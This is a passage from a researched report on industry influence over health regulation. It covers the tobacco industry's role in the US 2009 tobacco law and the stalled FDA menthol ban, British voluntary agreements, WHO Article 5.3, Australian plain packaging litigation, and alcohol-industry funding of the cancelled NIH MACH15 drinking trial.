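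Philip Morris had publicly favoured FDA regulation since at least 2001, although it had opposed the agency's 1996 attempt to regulate cigarettes under its powers over drugs and medical devices. The company said these positions were consistent because drug law requires products to be safe and effective, which would have forced the FDA to ban cigarettes. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning when it struck down the 1996 rule in 2000. Philip Morris argued that a law written for tobacco would instead give companies predictable rules and leave adults free to smoke.

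The company also had commercial reasons to support the bill. It sold about half of all American cigarettes, while R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard together sold about 38%. Both rivals opposed the bill, which some called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", as Oneindia (2007) reported. When a law restricts advertising, smaller brands lose their main means of winning smokers from the leader, and market shares tend to stay where they are. The law also exempted products already on sale by 15 February 2007 from FDA approval, while most genuinely new ones would need it. Some compliance costs are also fixed, which favors large companies. If keeping up with the rules cost every manufacturer $20 million a year, a company selling 8 billion packs would pay a quarter of a cent per pack, and one selling 100 million packs would pay 20 cents.

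Philip Morris had a third motive, according to its internal files. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone) reports that the company hoped regulation would repair its reputation and improve its position in lawsuits. A 1998 company paper proposed leaving it to the government to inform consumers about the inherent risks of smoking. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) interprets this as a plan to shift legal responsibility away from cigarette makers.

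Philip Morris did not get everything it wanted from the law. The FDA could order cuts in nicotine, though not to zero, and Congress dropped an earlier industry condition that the agency must not make cigarettes unacceptable to adult smokers. States kept the power to restrict tobacco sales. Reynolds, Lorillard and others challenged the law in court within months, and the U.S. government's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009) does not list Philip Morris among the plaintiffs.

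Glantz and colleagues thought health groups had conceded too much. The law required the FDA to consider whether a new standard would create demand for contraband, and it gave the tobacco industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Glantz and colleagues argued that the main terms dated from years when Republicans seemed likely to dominate government, and that Congress could have passed a stronger law after the 2008 election. But earlier versions had passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008 without becoming law, so the bill's supporters had reason to fear that a tougher version would fail too.

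### Thirteen years to a proposal

The House committee had called it "critical" that the government move quickly on menthol. The FDA's advisory committee reported in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. The advisory committee did not recommend any regulatory action, as Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold (2025) point out in *Into the Ashtray*, although campaigners describe its report as a recommendation to ban menthol.

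Reynolds and Lorillard sued over the committee's membership, arguing that some members had conflicts of interest because they had worked for companies that sell products for quitting smoking. The complaint was reasonable, and similar to the one health researchers make about scientists funded by tobacco companies. A federal judge agreed and called the committee's findings "at a minimum, suspect, and, at worst, untrustworthy". An appeals court overturned that decision because the companies had not shown an injury they could sue over.

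In 2013 some twenty health organisations petitioned the FDA to ban menthol cigarettes. The agency published a scientific review that year and asked the public for more information. It asked again in 2018, when the first Trump administration announced plans for a ban and then abandoned them in the face of opposition. The FDA still had not answered the petition in June 2020, when two campaign groups, the African American Tobacco Control Leadership Council and Action on Smoking and Health, sued to force a response. The American Medical Association and the National Medical Association later joined them. In April 2021, under a court order to respond, the FDA committed to proposing a ban within a year, and it proposed one on 28 April 2022.

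Menthol sales fell much less than other cigarette sales while the FDA deliberated. *Assessment of Menthol and Nonmenthol Cigarette Consumption in the US* (Delnevo, Giovenco and Villanti, 2020) estimated menthol sales by multiplying the number of cigarettes sold each year, from federal tax data, by menthol's market share, averaged from up to three sources.

| Cigarettes sold (billions) | 2000 | 2009 | 2018 | Change, 2009–2018 |
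|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menthol | 112.8 | 90.8 | 83.3 | −8% |
| Other | 322.8 | 227.0 | 152.0 | −33% |

Non-menthol cigarettes accounted for 91% of the fall in sales after 2009. Estimates of menthol's market share differ by up to 3.5 percentage points in some years, but all show it rising. This pattern is consistent with menthol making quitting harder, but also with smokers switching to menthol from other cigarettes, perhaps because of new products such as filters with a menthol capsule. Sales data are not enough to distinguish these explanations or estimate how many smokers an earlier ban would have helped to quit.

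### The White House review

The 2022 proposal would have banned menthol as a noticeable flavour in cigarettes one year after the final rule was published. It also covered flavoured filters, capsules and cards, even those sold separately. The FDA received 175,285 comments on the proposal and missed a deadline in August 2023. In October it sent the final text to the White House office that reviews major regulations, which gave the White House the chance to block the rule.

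Officials agreed to dozens of meetings with opponents of the ban, including civil rights advocates, business owners and law enforcement groups, according to Tobacco Reporter's *New Administration Withdraws FDA's Menthol Ban Bid* (2025). The government missed further deadlines in December 2023 and March 2024. On 2 April 2024 three health groups sued again. In the African American Tobacco Control Leadership Council's *Complaint* (2024), they asked the court to order the FDA to publish the rule. Later that month Xavier Becerra, the health secretary, postponed the ban indefinitely. He cited the "immense amount of feedback" and said further conversations would take significantly more time.

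In September the director of the FDA's tobacco centre told a House committee that the agency had not abandoned the ban and that the text was still with the White House. Donald Trump's second administration took office on 20 January 2025 and withdrew the rule the next day.

### The case against the ban, and who paid to make it

In 2014 Eric Garner, a Black man, died while New York police were trying to arrest him on suspicion of selling untaxed cigarettes. Many opponents of the menthol ban warned that it would create a new illegal market and more encounters like this. In Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban*, Andrea Villanti, a tobacco researcher at Rutgers University, calls this warning misleading because FDA standards govern what companies make and sell, not what people buy or smoke. She is right about the rule, but that doesn't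 fully answer the concern, because Garner was suspected of selling cigarettes and the FDA does not control how local officers treat street sellers.

Others objected on grounds of personal choice, and some added that a ban would single out the cigarettes most Black smokers choose. Supporters answered that Black communities had suffered most from the marketing and would gain most from a ban. Frank and colleagues cite two studies of public opinion that found no majority either way, and a third that found high support among Black, Hispanic and low-income people.

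Tobacco companies helped to amplify these objections. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that some of the civil rights and law enforcement groups that met White House officials had received industry money. An investigation cited in Tobacco Tactics' *Flavoured and Menthol Tobacco in the US* found that consultants for Reynolds did not always disclose who they worked for. Officials who counted the organisations against the ban therefore could not tell how many would have campaigned without the money, although a donation does not show that a group's concern is insincere.

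In *Public Comments and Federal Rulemaking for Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars*, Villanti, Tomaino and colleagues (2026) used software to find repeated wording in the comments. Of the comments on the menthol rule, 97% were form letters and 44% contained text from campaigns by specific tobacco companies. Reynolds and Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, both ran such campaigns. During the comment period, tobacco companies emailed customers links to websites that assembled a letter from prepared arguments and submitted it to the FDA.

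Only 3,342 of the menthol comments were unique, and 96% of those also opposed the ban. About a third of them warned of lost sales and revenue, and a quarter mentioned the illicit market. People who write to a regulator are not a random sample of the public, so these percentages do not measure public opinion, but they show that some opponents wrote in their own words.

### Evidence from Canada, Europe and Britain

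Canada and the European Union had already banned menthol cigarettes, so the forecasts of illegal trade can be compared with what happened there. Canada gave companies about six months to prepare for its national ban, which took effect in October 2017. Frank and colleagues cite research showing that Canadian menthol smokers became more likely to try to quit and to succeed. They also cite a review of 78 studies, which found that after a ban about a quarter of menthol smokers quit and half switched to another product or bought menthol in another jurisdiction.

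The European Union adopted its menthol ban in 2014 but delayed it until May 2020. Frank and colleagues write that companies used the six years to increase menthol sales. The companies also introduced products that the ban did not cover, such as menthol cigarillos and cards that flavour a pack of ordinary cigarettes. In Denmark, according to *The policy implementation playbook*, Japan Tobacco International defended its continued use of menthol as lawful because its cigarettes had no prominent menthol smell or taste. The company had an arguable case, because the European law banned a noticeable menthol flavour but not menthol as an ingredient.

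Great Britain applied the same ban. Buss, Tattan-Birch and colleagues (2024), in *Smoking prevalence and purchasing of menthol cigarettes since the menthol flavour ban*, used a monthly survey of British adults from October 2020 to March 2023. Of the 66,868 people with complete answers, 9,773 smoked cigarettes. The researchers asked them what flavour they usually smoked, including any flavour from capsules or cards, and where they had bought tobacco in the previous six months.

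The share of smokers who said they smoked menthol fell from 16.2% at the start of the survey period to 13.7% at the end, a change that could be due to chance. About a million people still smoked menthol nearly three years after the ban. The share fell from 25.7% to 19.4% among smokers aged 18 to 24, and from 22.5% to 8.1% in Wales. The survey period began after the ban, so these figures don't capture smokers who quit or switched immediately. Earlier English data show a much sharper fall among young people who had smoked in the past month, from 12.1% smoking menthol in February 2020 to 3.0% that August.

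Among menthol smokers, 14.8% had bought from an illicit source, compared with 12.5% of those who smoked only unflavoured cigarettes. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, and about 94% of both groups had also bought legally. Buss and colleagues concluded that illicit purchases did not explain why so many people still smoked menthol. The more likely explanation is that people could legally buy flavour cards, menthol filters and cigarettes that tasted of menthol but were not labelled as menthol.

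The British result is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast of a large black market than it might seem, because smokers who can get menthol legally have little need for smugglers. The American proposal would have closed the loophole for accessories, which might have led more people to quit and more to buy illegally. The survey also cannot settle the argument about policing, since it did not ask about encounters with police and British policing differs from American policing.

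### How a delay became a defeat

The dates don't fit well with the idea, suggested by Becerra's explanation, that form letters stopped the ban. Sorting the letters may have slowed the FDA, but it finished its final text 14 months after comments closed in August 2022, and it still wanted the ban. The White House then held the rule for another 15 months. Steven Balla, who studies rulemaking at George Washington University, told The Examination that mass comment campaigns usually have little effect because agencies respond to the substance of comments, not their number. The volume of comments may have given officials a convenient reason for a decision they made on other grounds.

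The 2024 election is the most plausible of those grounds. President Biden needed Black voters, and a conservative group had bought television advertisements against the ban in late 2023. His advisers could have feared losing votes even without tobacco industry spending. But industry money had helped build the opposition they were responding to, and nobody outside the White House can say how much smaller that opposition would have been without it.

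British American Tobacco, which owns Reynolds, and its affiliates also made nearly $23 million in political contributions in 2024, mostly to Republicans, up from $4–5 million in previous years. Reynolds gave $10 million to a group backing Trump. This shows what the company hoped for, but it doesn't show that the donation changed Trump's decision. Associated Press' *Trump administration has withdrawn a federal rule which would have phased out* (2025) notes that tobacco companies have typically faced lighter regulation under Republicans, so he might have made the same decision without the donation. However, his first administration had planned a menthol ban in 2018.

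The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's test. The FDA had stated the public interest, policy moved away from it, and the companies plainly intended that shift and worked for it. But there is no proof that their work caused an appreciable share of the shift.

The postponement probably mattered more than any single argument. A new administration can withdraw an unpublished rule in a day, but to repeal a published one it generally has to go through a new rulemaking and defend its reasons in court. If the Biden White House had released the text by its March 2024 deadline, the companies would probably have sued and the ban could still have failed, but it would have been harder to remove.

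The health groups dropped their lawsuit on 27 October 2025. They cited a lack of progress in the courts and said they would focus on local campaigns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Tobacco Groups Drop Suit Over FDA Delay in Banning Menthol* (2025). The 2009 law allows such campaigns because it left states the power to ban sales. Massachusetts banned menthol cigarette sales from June 2020, and California followed, but companies there replaced menthol with synthetic cooling chemicals and sold the new versions as non-menthol.

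In May 2026 Frank and colleagues still described the federal ban as stalled. That month *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that the FDA had loosened its regulation of new vapes and nicotine pouches, which could bring hundreds more products to market.

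## Tobacco rules that passed: from voluntary agreements to Article 5.3 and plain packaging

For nearly thirty years, British tobacco companies could hold up rules on cigarettes without a White House review, because ministers usually negotiated with them instead of legislating. That arrangement began to break down in 1989, when European governments overrode Britain's objections. The companies later lost two larger contests, when most of the world's governments joined a treaty that commits them to protect health policy from the industry, and when Australia removed branding from cigarette packs despite legal challenges in three forums.

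### Britain's voluntary agreements, 1962–1991

In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians published a report called *Smoking and Health*. It recommended limits on cigarette advertising, higher tobacco taxes and tighter controls on sales to children, according to *Key dates in tobacco regulation*, a chronology by the British campaign group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH). Cigarette sales fell for the first time in a decade.

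The government banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, but after that it relied mostly on persuasion. In 1966 it asked tobacco companies to withdraw coupon schemes, and they refused. The next year the health minister promised a law to control coupons and other promotions, but the government never passed one.

In March 1971 Keith Joseph, the minister responsible for health, met executives from Imperial, Carreras and Gallaher and settled the first voluntary agreement. Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament, lists its terms. Packs would carry the words "Smoking can damage your health" in the government's name, so the manufacturers did not have to say it themselves. A new scientific committee would include scientists from the industry. Joseph did not expect to impose further health requirements on manufacturers before the end of 1972. If the government wanted more, it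 would first discuss with the industry whether a voluntary agreement could achieve it. The promise of consultation probably helped the companies more than the warning hurt them, because it gave them an early say over every later proposal.

The companies extended the agreement in 1972 and added "health hints" to packs, such as advice to "leave a long stub". A smoker who followed that advice would still buy cigarettes, and perhaps more of them. *Post war smoking policy in the UK* describes how the idea of "safer smoking" won support in public health circles as well as in the industry during the 1970s.

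The agreements left a lot of room for evasion. At Wimbledon in 1982 Martina Navratilova wore tennis clothes with the logo of Kim, a cigarette brand, and its owner BAT Industries apologised to the government. A 1987 survey found that, more than twenty years after the ban on television cigarette advertising, sponsored sport gave tobacco companies the equivalent of 700 thirty-second commercials a year, almost all on the BBC. In 1986 the companies agreed to stop advertising in certain women's magazines with many young readers. Five years later ASH reported that nearly seven million women aged 15 to 24 still saw cigarette advertisements in women's magazines, though that figure may reflect how few magazines the agreement covered as much as any breach of it.

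Some terms helped the industry directly. Under a 1982 agreement, the companies offered £11 million to a new Health Promotion Research Trust, which could fund research on many health topics but not on tobacco use. American companies had shown the same preference for "safe" research.

The voluntary system had some effect. When the advertising industry's self-regulator applied a stricter code in 1976, the Marlboro cowboy and the Rothmans pilot immediately disappeared from British advertisements. Smoking also fell, from 46% of adults in 1974 to under a third by 1988, but tax rises and publicity about the medical evidence could explain this as easily as the agreements could.

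Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, cite a 1989 strategic planning document for a major UK-based tobacco company as evidence that companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective. They argue that companies promoted the agreements anyway to head off binding rules and to gain access to ministers and credibility with them. The document is good evidence of what people around one company believed in 1989, but weaker evidence of what every company intended in 1971.

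In 1989 European health ministers voted for larger, compulsory warnings on cigarette packs, despite British opposition. Britain therefore had to make health warnings a legal requirement, which it did for the first time in 1991. The warnings covered 6% of the pack face, slightly more than the European minimum of 4%. The companies' good relations with British ministers gave them less influence once ministers from other countries shared the decision.

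By Carpenter and Moss's test, this period is closer to capture than the American menthol case. The government repeatedly put off binding rules over decades, as the industry wanted. It is harder to show that the industry caused the delay, because ministers had other reasons to hesitate. Smoking was normal, and some health experts hoped to make it safer. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, since a voluntary warning was still better than none.

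### From the released files to a treaty

According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* (McHardy, 2021), the academics Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor proposed an international tobacco treaty in 1993. Researchers published the first studies of the tobacco companies' internal files two years later. The idea of a treaty therefore came before these studies, but Gilmore and colleagues credit the files with helping to start the negotiations and with the inclusion of Article 5.3. A committee of experts examined the files for the World Health Organization (WHO), and WHO's member states cited its findings when they declared that the industry had operated for years "with the express intention of subverting the role of governments".

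The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, took effect in 2005 and had 182 parties by 2021. Article 5.3 obliges them, within the limits of their national law, to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. The article is binding but short, and the detail is in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the parties adopted unanimously in 2008. Governments need only follow the guidelines as far as they can. The guidelines start from the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Many of the recommendations would have ruled out what Hansard and ASH record Britain doing during its partnership years.

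| What the guidelines recommend | What Britain had done |
|---|---|
| Refuse voluntary codes that companies offer in place of binding rules | Relied on voluntary agreements for pack warnings from 1971 to 1991 |
| Keep tobacco employees off bodies that set or implement tobacco policy | Put industry scientists on a joint committee |
| Deal with companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible | Promised to discuss any further measures with manufacturers first |
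| Refuse industry involvement in youth and public education | Agreed in 1986 that companies would spend £1 million a year on publicity against selling cigarettes to children |
| Accept no contributions from the industry | Made an agreement in 1982 that included the industry's £11 million research trust |

Under the Article 5.3 guidelines, governments should also make officials declare past or planned work for tobacco companies and sell any shares in them. They should ban the industry's political donations or require companies to disclose them in full, and penalise companies that supply false information. Countries that own a tobacco company should treat it like any other. The industry's three non-voting seats on the FDA's advisory committee would conflict with these recommendations, but the United States never ratified the treaty.

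### How well governments apply Article 5.3

Governments have applied the Article 5.3 guidelines unevenly. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) cites an analysis of national laws, official guidance and reports to WHO that found governments had implemented only 16% of the recommendations. In 2021, 73% of parties reported taking "some measures" over the previous three years, but a government can report this after adopting just one measure.

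*Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) is a survey in which civil society groups score their own countries from public information. It reports that nine countries have written Article 5.3 into national legislation. Of the 90 countries that updated an earlier score, 46 got worse and 34 improved. The scores are only a rough guide, partly because they can include outcomes whose cause is disputed. For example, New Zealand fell from second place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) gives the repeal of the smokefree generation law as one of the main reasons. The lower ranking is therefore not evidence that tobacco companies caused the repeal.

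Health ministries are usually the strictest about contact with the industry, so companies approach other parts of government. *‘That is a Ministry of Health thing’*, a study of Uganda, found that officials widely saw Article 5.3 as the health ministry's responsibility alone. Uganda has one of the better laws on the subject, yet in April 2025 a parliamentary finance committee invited comments on tobacco taxes from British American Tobacco's local subsidiary, a manufacturers' association, the American Chamber of Commerce and a group called the Uganda Tobacco Tax Alliance. Finance officials have a legitimate reason to ask how a tax will affect sales and smuggling. But a committee that hears the same case from a company and several of its allies may overestimate how broad the support for it is.

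Lobbyists have also worked through parliaments. In Slovenia, 38 members introduced an amendment to postpone plain packaging by three years, and documents from the country's anti-corruption commission showed that they had copied lobbyists' text into its explanatory notes. In Malaysia, the health ministry wanted to ban tobacco sales to anyone born from 2007 onwards, much as New Zealand had planned. Parliament passed the wider law without that clause, and the deputy health minister admitted to members that the tobacco and vape industry had successfully lobbied to remove it. Similar evidence that lobbying caused the change is missing for New Zealand, although one minister's account does not rule out other reasons in Malaysia.

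New products have also given companies a reason to ask for meetings. *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons* examines tobacco companies' part in a British parliamentary inquiry into e-cigarettes, and how investing in these products could help them regain access to policymakers. The companies can reasonably ask to be heard about products that may be less harmful than cigarettes, but Gilmore and colleagues argue that the conflict of interest comes from a company's need to maximise profit, whatever it sells.

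The effects of Article 5.3 are harder to judge where governments do apply it. *Implementing the World Health Organization*, a study of 17 Indian states, includes an account from one state that industry visits to health officials, once common, stopped after the state adopted a policy. Many participants said they could not tell what effect it had because nobody was monitoring what the companies did. Ralston and colleagues also describe the evidence of effectiveness at national level as limited.

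### Plain packaging in Australia

Australia announced in 2010 that it would require plain packaging and passed the law in 2011. Since December 2012, companies have had to sell cigarettes there in packs with no logos, brand imagery or promotional text. The brand name appears in a standard colour, size and typeface, and graphic health warnings cover 75% of the front and 90% of the back. The aim was to make cigarettes less appealing, make the warnings more effective and stop packs from misleading smokers about the harms of smoking.

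*The Australia* (2021), by the McCabe Centre, an Australian legal centre that works on cancer, describes the legal challenges, all of which failed.

| Challenge | Who brought it | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional case in the High Court of Australia | Four multinational tobacco companies | 2011 to 2012 | Dismissed with costs |
| Claim under a 1993 investment treaty | Philip Morris Asia | 2011 to 2015, then 2017 for costs | Tribunal refused to hear the claim |
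| World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute | Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras, Indonesia and, until 2015, Ukraine | 2012 to 2020 | Australia won on every claim |

The investment claim relied on a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. Such treaties let a foreign investor take a government to an international tribunal instead of a national court, and the tribunal can award damages. According to Packaging News' *Plain packaging stoush comes to a bitter end*, Philip Morris wanted Australia to scrap the law or pay at least US$4.2 billion. But the company had moved ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong only in 2011, after Australia had announced its plans for plain packaging. In December 2015, the tribunal called the claim "an abuse of rights" because the company had restructured when it could already foresee the dispute.

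Philip Morris International's *Philip Morris Asia Limited Comments on Tribunal's Decision to Decline Jurisdiction* (2015) states that nothing in the decision "addresses, let alone validates, plain packaging". That was accurate, because the tribunal had ruled only on whether it could hear the claim. The merits remained open under international law until the WTO dispute.

Only governments can bring cases at the WTO. The complaining countries argued that plain packaging restricted trade more than necessary and unjustifiably interfered with trademarks. Tobacco companies had long made a similar argument. It is not frivolous, since cigarettes are legal and a company may spend decades and large sums building a brand. The WTO panel and the appeal judges found that trade rules let a trademark's owner stop others from using it but do not give the owner a right to use it.

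In 2018 the panel also found that plain packaging had contributed to a fall in smoking and had not increased illicit trade. It rejected the idea that branding only moves existing smokers from one brand to another. According to the WTO's *Australia*, a summary of the case, the appeal judges found that the panel had been wrong to conclude that the complainants' alternative policies would do less for public health than plain packaging. They also found that it had treated the complainants unfairly over part of the statistical evidence. The judges still upheld the result in June 2020, because the alternatives would have restricted trade as much as plain packaging did and the statistical error was not serious enough to change the findings.

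Gannon, Bach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* that a company can profit from a lawsuit it loses if the case delays the rule. Lawsuits did not delay plain packaging in Australia. The High Court decided quickly, and plain packs went on sale while the investment claim and the first WTO complaints were still pending. The American menthol ban stalled before it became binding, but the Australian Parliament had already passed its law, and no body with the power to suspend it did so.

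### Did the lawsuits deter other countries?

The companies could still gain if the cases frightened governments elsewhere. Sydney Business Insights' *A half-burnt cigarette* states that the investment claim scared other countries out of copying Australia. Even a government that is 95% sure of defeating a $4.2 billion claim faces an expected loss of 0.05 × $4.2 billion, or $210 million, before legal fees. A tribunal might award much less than a company asks for, but the full figure may still deter a finance minister.

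Winning was also expensive. Australia spent almost A$24 million on outside lawyers and arbitration in the investment case. In 2017 the tribunal ordered Philip Morris Asia to reimburse some of Australia's costs, leaving taxpayers to pay about A$12 million. Uruguay, which faced a similar claim from Philip Morris over larger health warnings, relied on Bloomberg's foundation to pay its legal costs.

Britain, France, Norway and Ireland adopted plain packaging anyway and survived lawsuits over it, but all four are wealthy and could afford the lawyers. The threat of lawsuits probably deterred poorer countries more, though it is hard to count the governments that dropped the idea, since they have little reason to admit that it changed their minds. The McCabe Centre expects the WTO ruling to give more countries the confidence to proceed.

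The tobacco treaty also helps. McHardy argues that a binding treaty strengthens a government's position in court and so weakens the threat of litigation. But the treaty did not give Australia an automatic defence. WTO rules presume that a regulation based on an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The panel decided that the treaty's guidelines on plain packaging were not such a standard, so Australia had to win on the evidence.

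### The case for hearing the industry

Under Article 5.3, officials are meant to treat one legal industry differently from all others, and many find this uncomfortable. *‘They have a right to participate as a stakeholder’*, a study of Ethiopia, describes how the duty to limit contact with tobacco companies conflicts with the usual practice of consulting everyone a policy affects. Officials follow that practice partly out of fairness and partly because manufacturers know things about their products and supply chains that officials don't. When the EPA assessed second-hand smoke, some of the tobacco companies' criticisms were valid and improved the final report.

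The guidelines for Article 5.3 still allow the contact with industry that officials need in order to regulate, and recommend public hearings and published records. Gilmore and colleagues distinguish developing a policy, which they say governments should do without the industry, from implementing it, when consultation may be necessary. For example, a ministry could decide on its own that packs must be plain and then ask manufacturers how long they need to change their printing. In Australia, the companies also argued their case in the High Court.

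This answers the complaint about fairness better than the one about expertise. Technical mistakes often enter a rule while officials are designing it, as with the wording that let manufacturers keep using menthol as an ingredient in Europe. Officials could get advice from independent chemists, or ask companies for written evidence and publish it. The guidelines also don't specify which contacts are "strictly necessary", so a cautious official may refuse useful ones and a sympathetic official may allow almost anything.

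Gilmore and colleagues would extend the same protection to any policy that could cost a product's makers money. The guidelines rest partly on tobacco being addictive and lethal, so extending them to alcohol, gambling or AI companies requires a separate argument. British governments have not accepted that argument and still work in partnership with the alcohol and gambling industries.

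## Alcohol companies and the evidence behind US drinking advice, 2013–2026

No treaty requires governments to keep alcohol companies at a distance, the way Article 5.3 does for tobacco companies. In 2013 officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, sought funding from alcohol companies for a trial of moderate drinking. A decade later the industry campaigned against another government study, which it had not funded. Both studies could have influenced the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, the official advice on food and drink. Until 2025 the guidelines advised men to have no more than two drinks a day and women no more than one. A standard American drink contains 14 grams of alcohol, about as much as a 12-ounce can of beer.

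### The scientific case for a trial

In 1974 Arthur Klatsky and colleagues reported that people who never drank had more heart attacks than people who did. Dozens of later studies found a J-shaped curve, in which moderate drinkers had the lowest death rates, abstainers slightly higher rates and heavy drinkers much higher rates. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* (Oppenheimer and Bayer, 2019) traces how the J-shaped curve became the accepted view and then came under attack.

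The British physician Gerald Shaper objected in 1988 that many abstainers are former drinkers, who tend to be older and in worse health. Suppose that moderate drinking has no effect, and that over ten years 10% of healthy people die, compared with 20% of people who gave up alcohol because they were ill. If a fifth of the non-drinkers in a study are people who gave up, 12% of the non-drinkers will die, compared with 10% of the drinkers, so drinking will appear to cut the risk of death by a sixth. In 2006 Kaye Fillmore, Tim Stockwell and colleagues re-examined 54 studies and found only seven free of such errors. Those seven showed no significant difference in mortality between drinkers and long-term abstainers.

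Moderate drinkers may also be richer or healthier in ways that researchers fail to measure. A randomised trial avoids both problems because it assigns people to drink or abstain at random. Observational studies had earlier suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, but a randomised trial then found that it raised the risk of heart disease. Officials who wanted a trial of alcohol therefore had a good scientific reason.

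But those officials also had a view on the answer. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, the part of NIH that studies drinking, had publicly supported the claim of a protective effect since at least 1992.

### Selling the trial to the industry

The institute probably could not pay for such a large trial itself. In June 2013 its staff wrote what they called a business plan for industry funding. Under the plan, the institute would control the design and the publications, and scientists would credit the money to NIH grants instead of to the companies that funded them. Rabin's *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking* reports that the staff also expected the industry to be able to use the results, once public, for "whatever arguments and claims they choose".

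In *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020) analysed the emails that NIH later released. They found that researchers made the first approach, to the spirits company Diageo, in 2013. Trade associations and other producers joined the discussions, and the International Center for Alcohol Policies, which the companies funded, collected their questions. The companies asked whether breast cancer would be an outcome, whether the trial would exclude women with a family history of it, and how the scientists would communicate negative results.

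On a conference call in December 2014, a representative of the drinks company Suntory asked whether the scientists would publish results that were "less desirable". Kenneth Mukamal, the Harvard researcher who became the trial's lead investigator, said they would, but added that they were not enrolling people at high risk of breast cancer. Two months later, Mukamal and institute staff edited an email to an industry group, adding that an important finding "will be showing that moderate drinking is safe". The trial did not enroll anyone until three years later.

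Staff at the institute kept these contacts from their superiors. In a June 2013 email, a staff member warned that a senior official "knows NOTHING about the possible funding source" and suggested leaving it that way. Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency* reports that the scientists also didn't mention the meetings to the foundation that handles NIH's private donations and is responsible for stopping donors from influencing research. Peer reviewers warned that industry input could bias the findings, and a senior institute staff member advised Mukamal's team to ignore them.

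Mukamal won the grant for the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial (MACH15) in 2016. An earlier idea had been to call the trial "Cheers". Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard pledged $67.7 million of its budget, which is usually estimated at about $100 million.

### How a trial can show benefits and miss harms

The investigators planned to recruit 7,800 people aged 50 or over with an above-average risk of heart disease. They would advise half to have one drink a day and half to abstain, and follow them for about six years on average. They would compare how many in each group developed cardiovascular disease or diabetes.

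NIH commissioned new reviews of this design in 2018. The reviewers thought the trial was too small and too short to assess cancer, and they noted that its main outcome left out heart failure, which alcohol may worsen. They concluded that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms".

The problem is statistical power, a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists. Suppose half the participants are women, three in every 1,000 of them develop breast cancer each year, and a daily drink raises that risk by 10%. Over six years there would be, on average, about 35 cases among the 1,950 women who abstain and about 39 among the 1,950 who drink. Chance alone would commonly shift the gap between two such groups by eight or nine cases, so researchers could not tell whether drinking caused the extra four. Detecting the increase reliably would take nearly fifty times as many women.

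If 2% of the abstainers had a heart attack or similar event each year, and a daily drink cut this by a quarter, there would be 468 events among abstainers and 351 among drinkers. Mukamal had estimated a benefit of roughly this size in 2001 for about two drinks a day. Chance typically produces a gap of about 29 events, so the trial would almost certainly detect a gap of 117. Cancers also grow slowly, so a six-year trial would miss many of those that a new drinking habit had started.

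With a result like this, a company could have cited a randomised trial, the strongest kind of medical evidence, that found fewer heart attacks and no significant rise in cancer. The scientists told grant reviewers in 2016 that the trial was "not powered to identify negative health effects".

In defence of the MACH15 team, researchers usually choose the size of a trial to suit its main outcome, and heart disease kills far more people than breast cancer does. A publicly funded Spanish trial has a similar weakness. *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* (Martínez-González, Barbería-Latasa and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to advise more than 10,000 regular drinkers either to stop or to drink moderately for four years. The researchers concede that this may be too short to detect effects on cancer, and hope to extend the follow-up to ten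 years. But they count cancer, injuries and liver cirrhosis in the main outcome. The short duration of MACH15 was therefore not in itself a sign of industry influence, but the plan to present its results as proof of safety was much harder to defend.

### The end of the trial

In July 2017 the New York Times reported that alcohol companies were funding the trial. The institute's director told the newspaper that donors had no input, and Mukamal said that he had "literally no contact with the alcohol industry" while planning it. Recruitment began early in 2018. In March the Times published evidence of the meetings, and in May NIH's director, Francis Collins, suspended the trial and ordered two investigations. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew on 9 June. On 15 June Collins accepted his advisers' unanimous recommendation to end the trial, which had enrolled 105 people, according to Healio (2018).

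Collins doubted that the results could still be credible enough to influence anyone. NPR's *NIH cancels study of possible alcohol effects* (2018) reports that George Koob, the director of the alcohol institute, called the trial "irrevocably damaged". Mukamal and his colleagues stood by the trial's scientific integrity. By then the trial had used $11.8 million of the donations and $4 million of the institute's own money.

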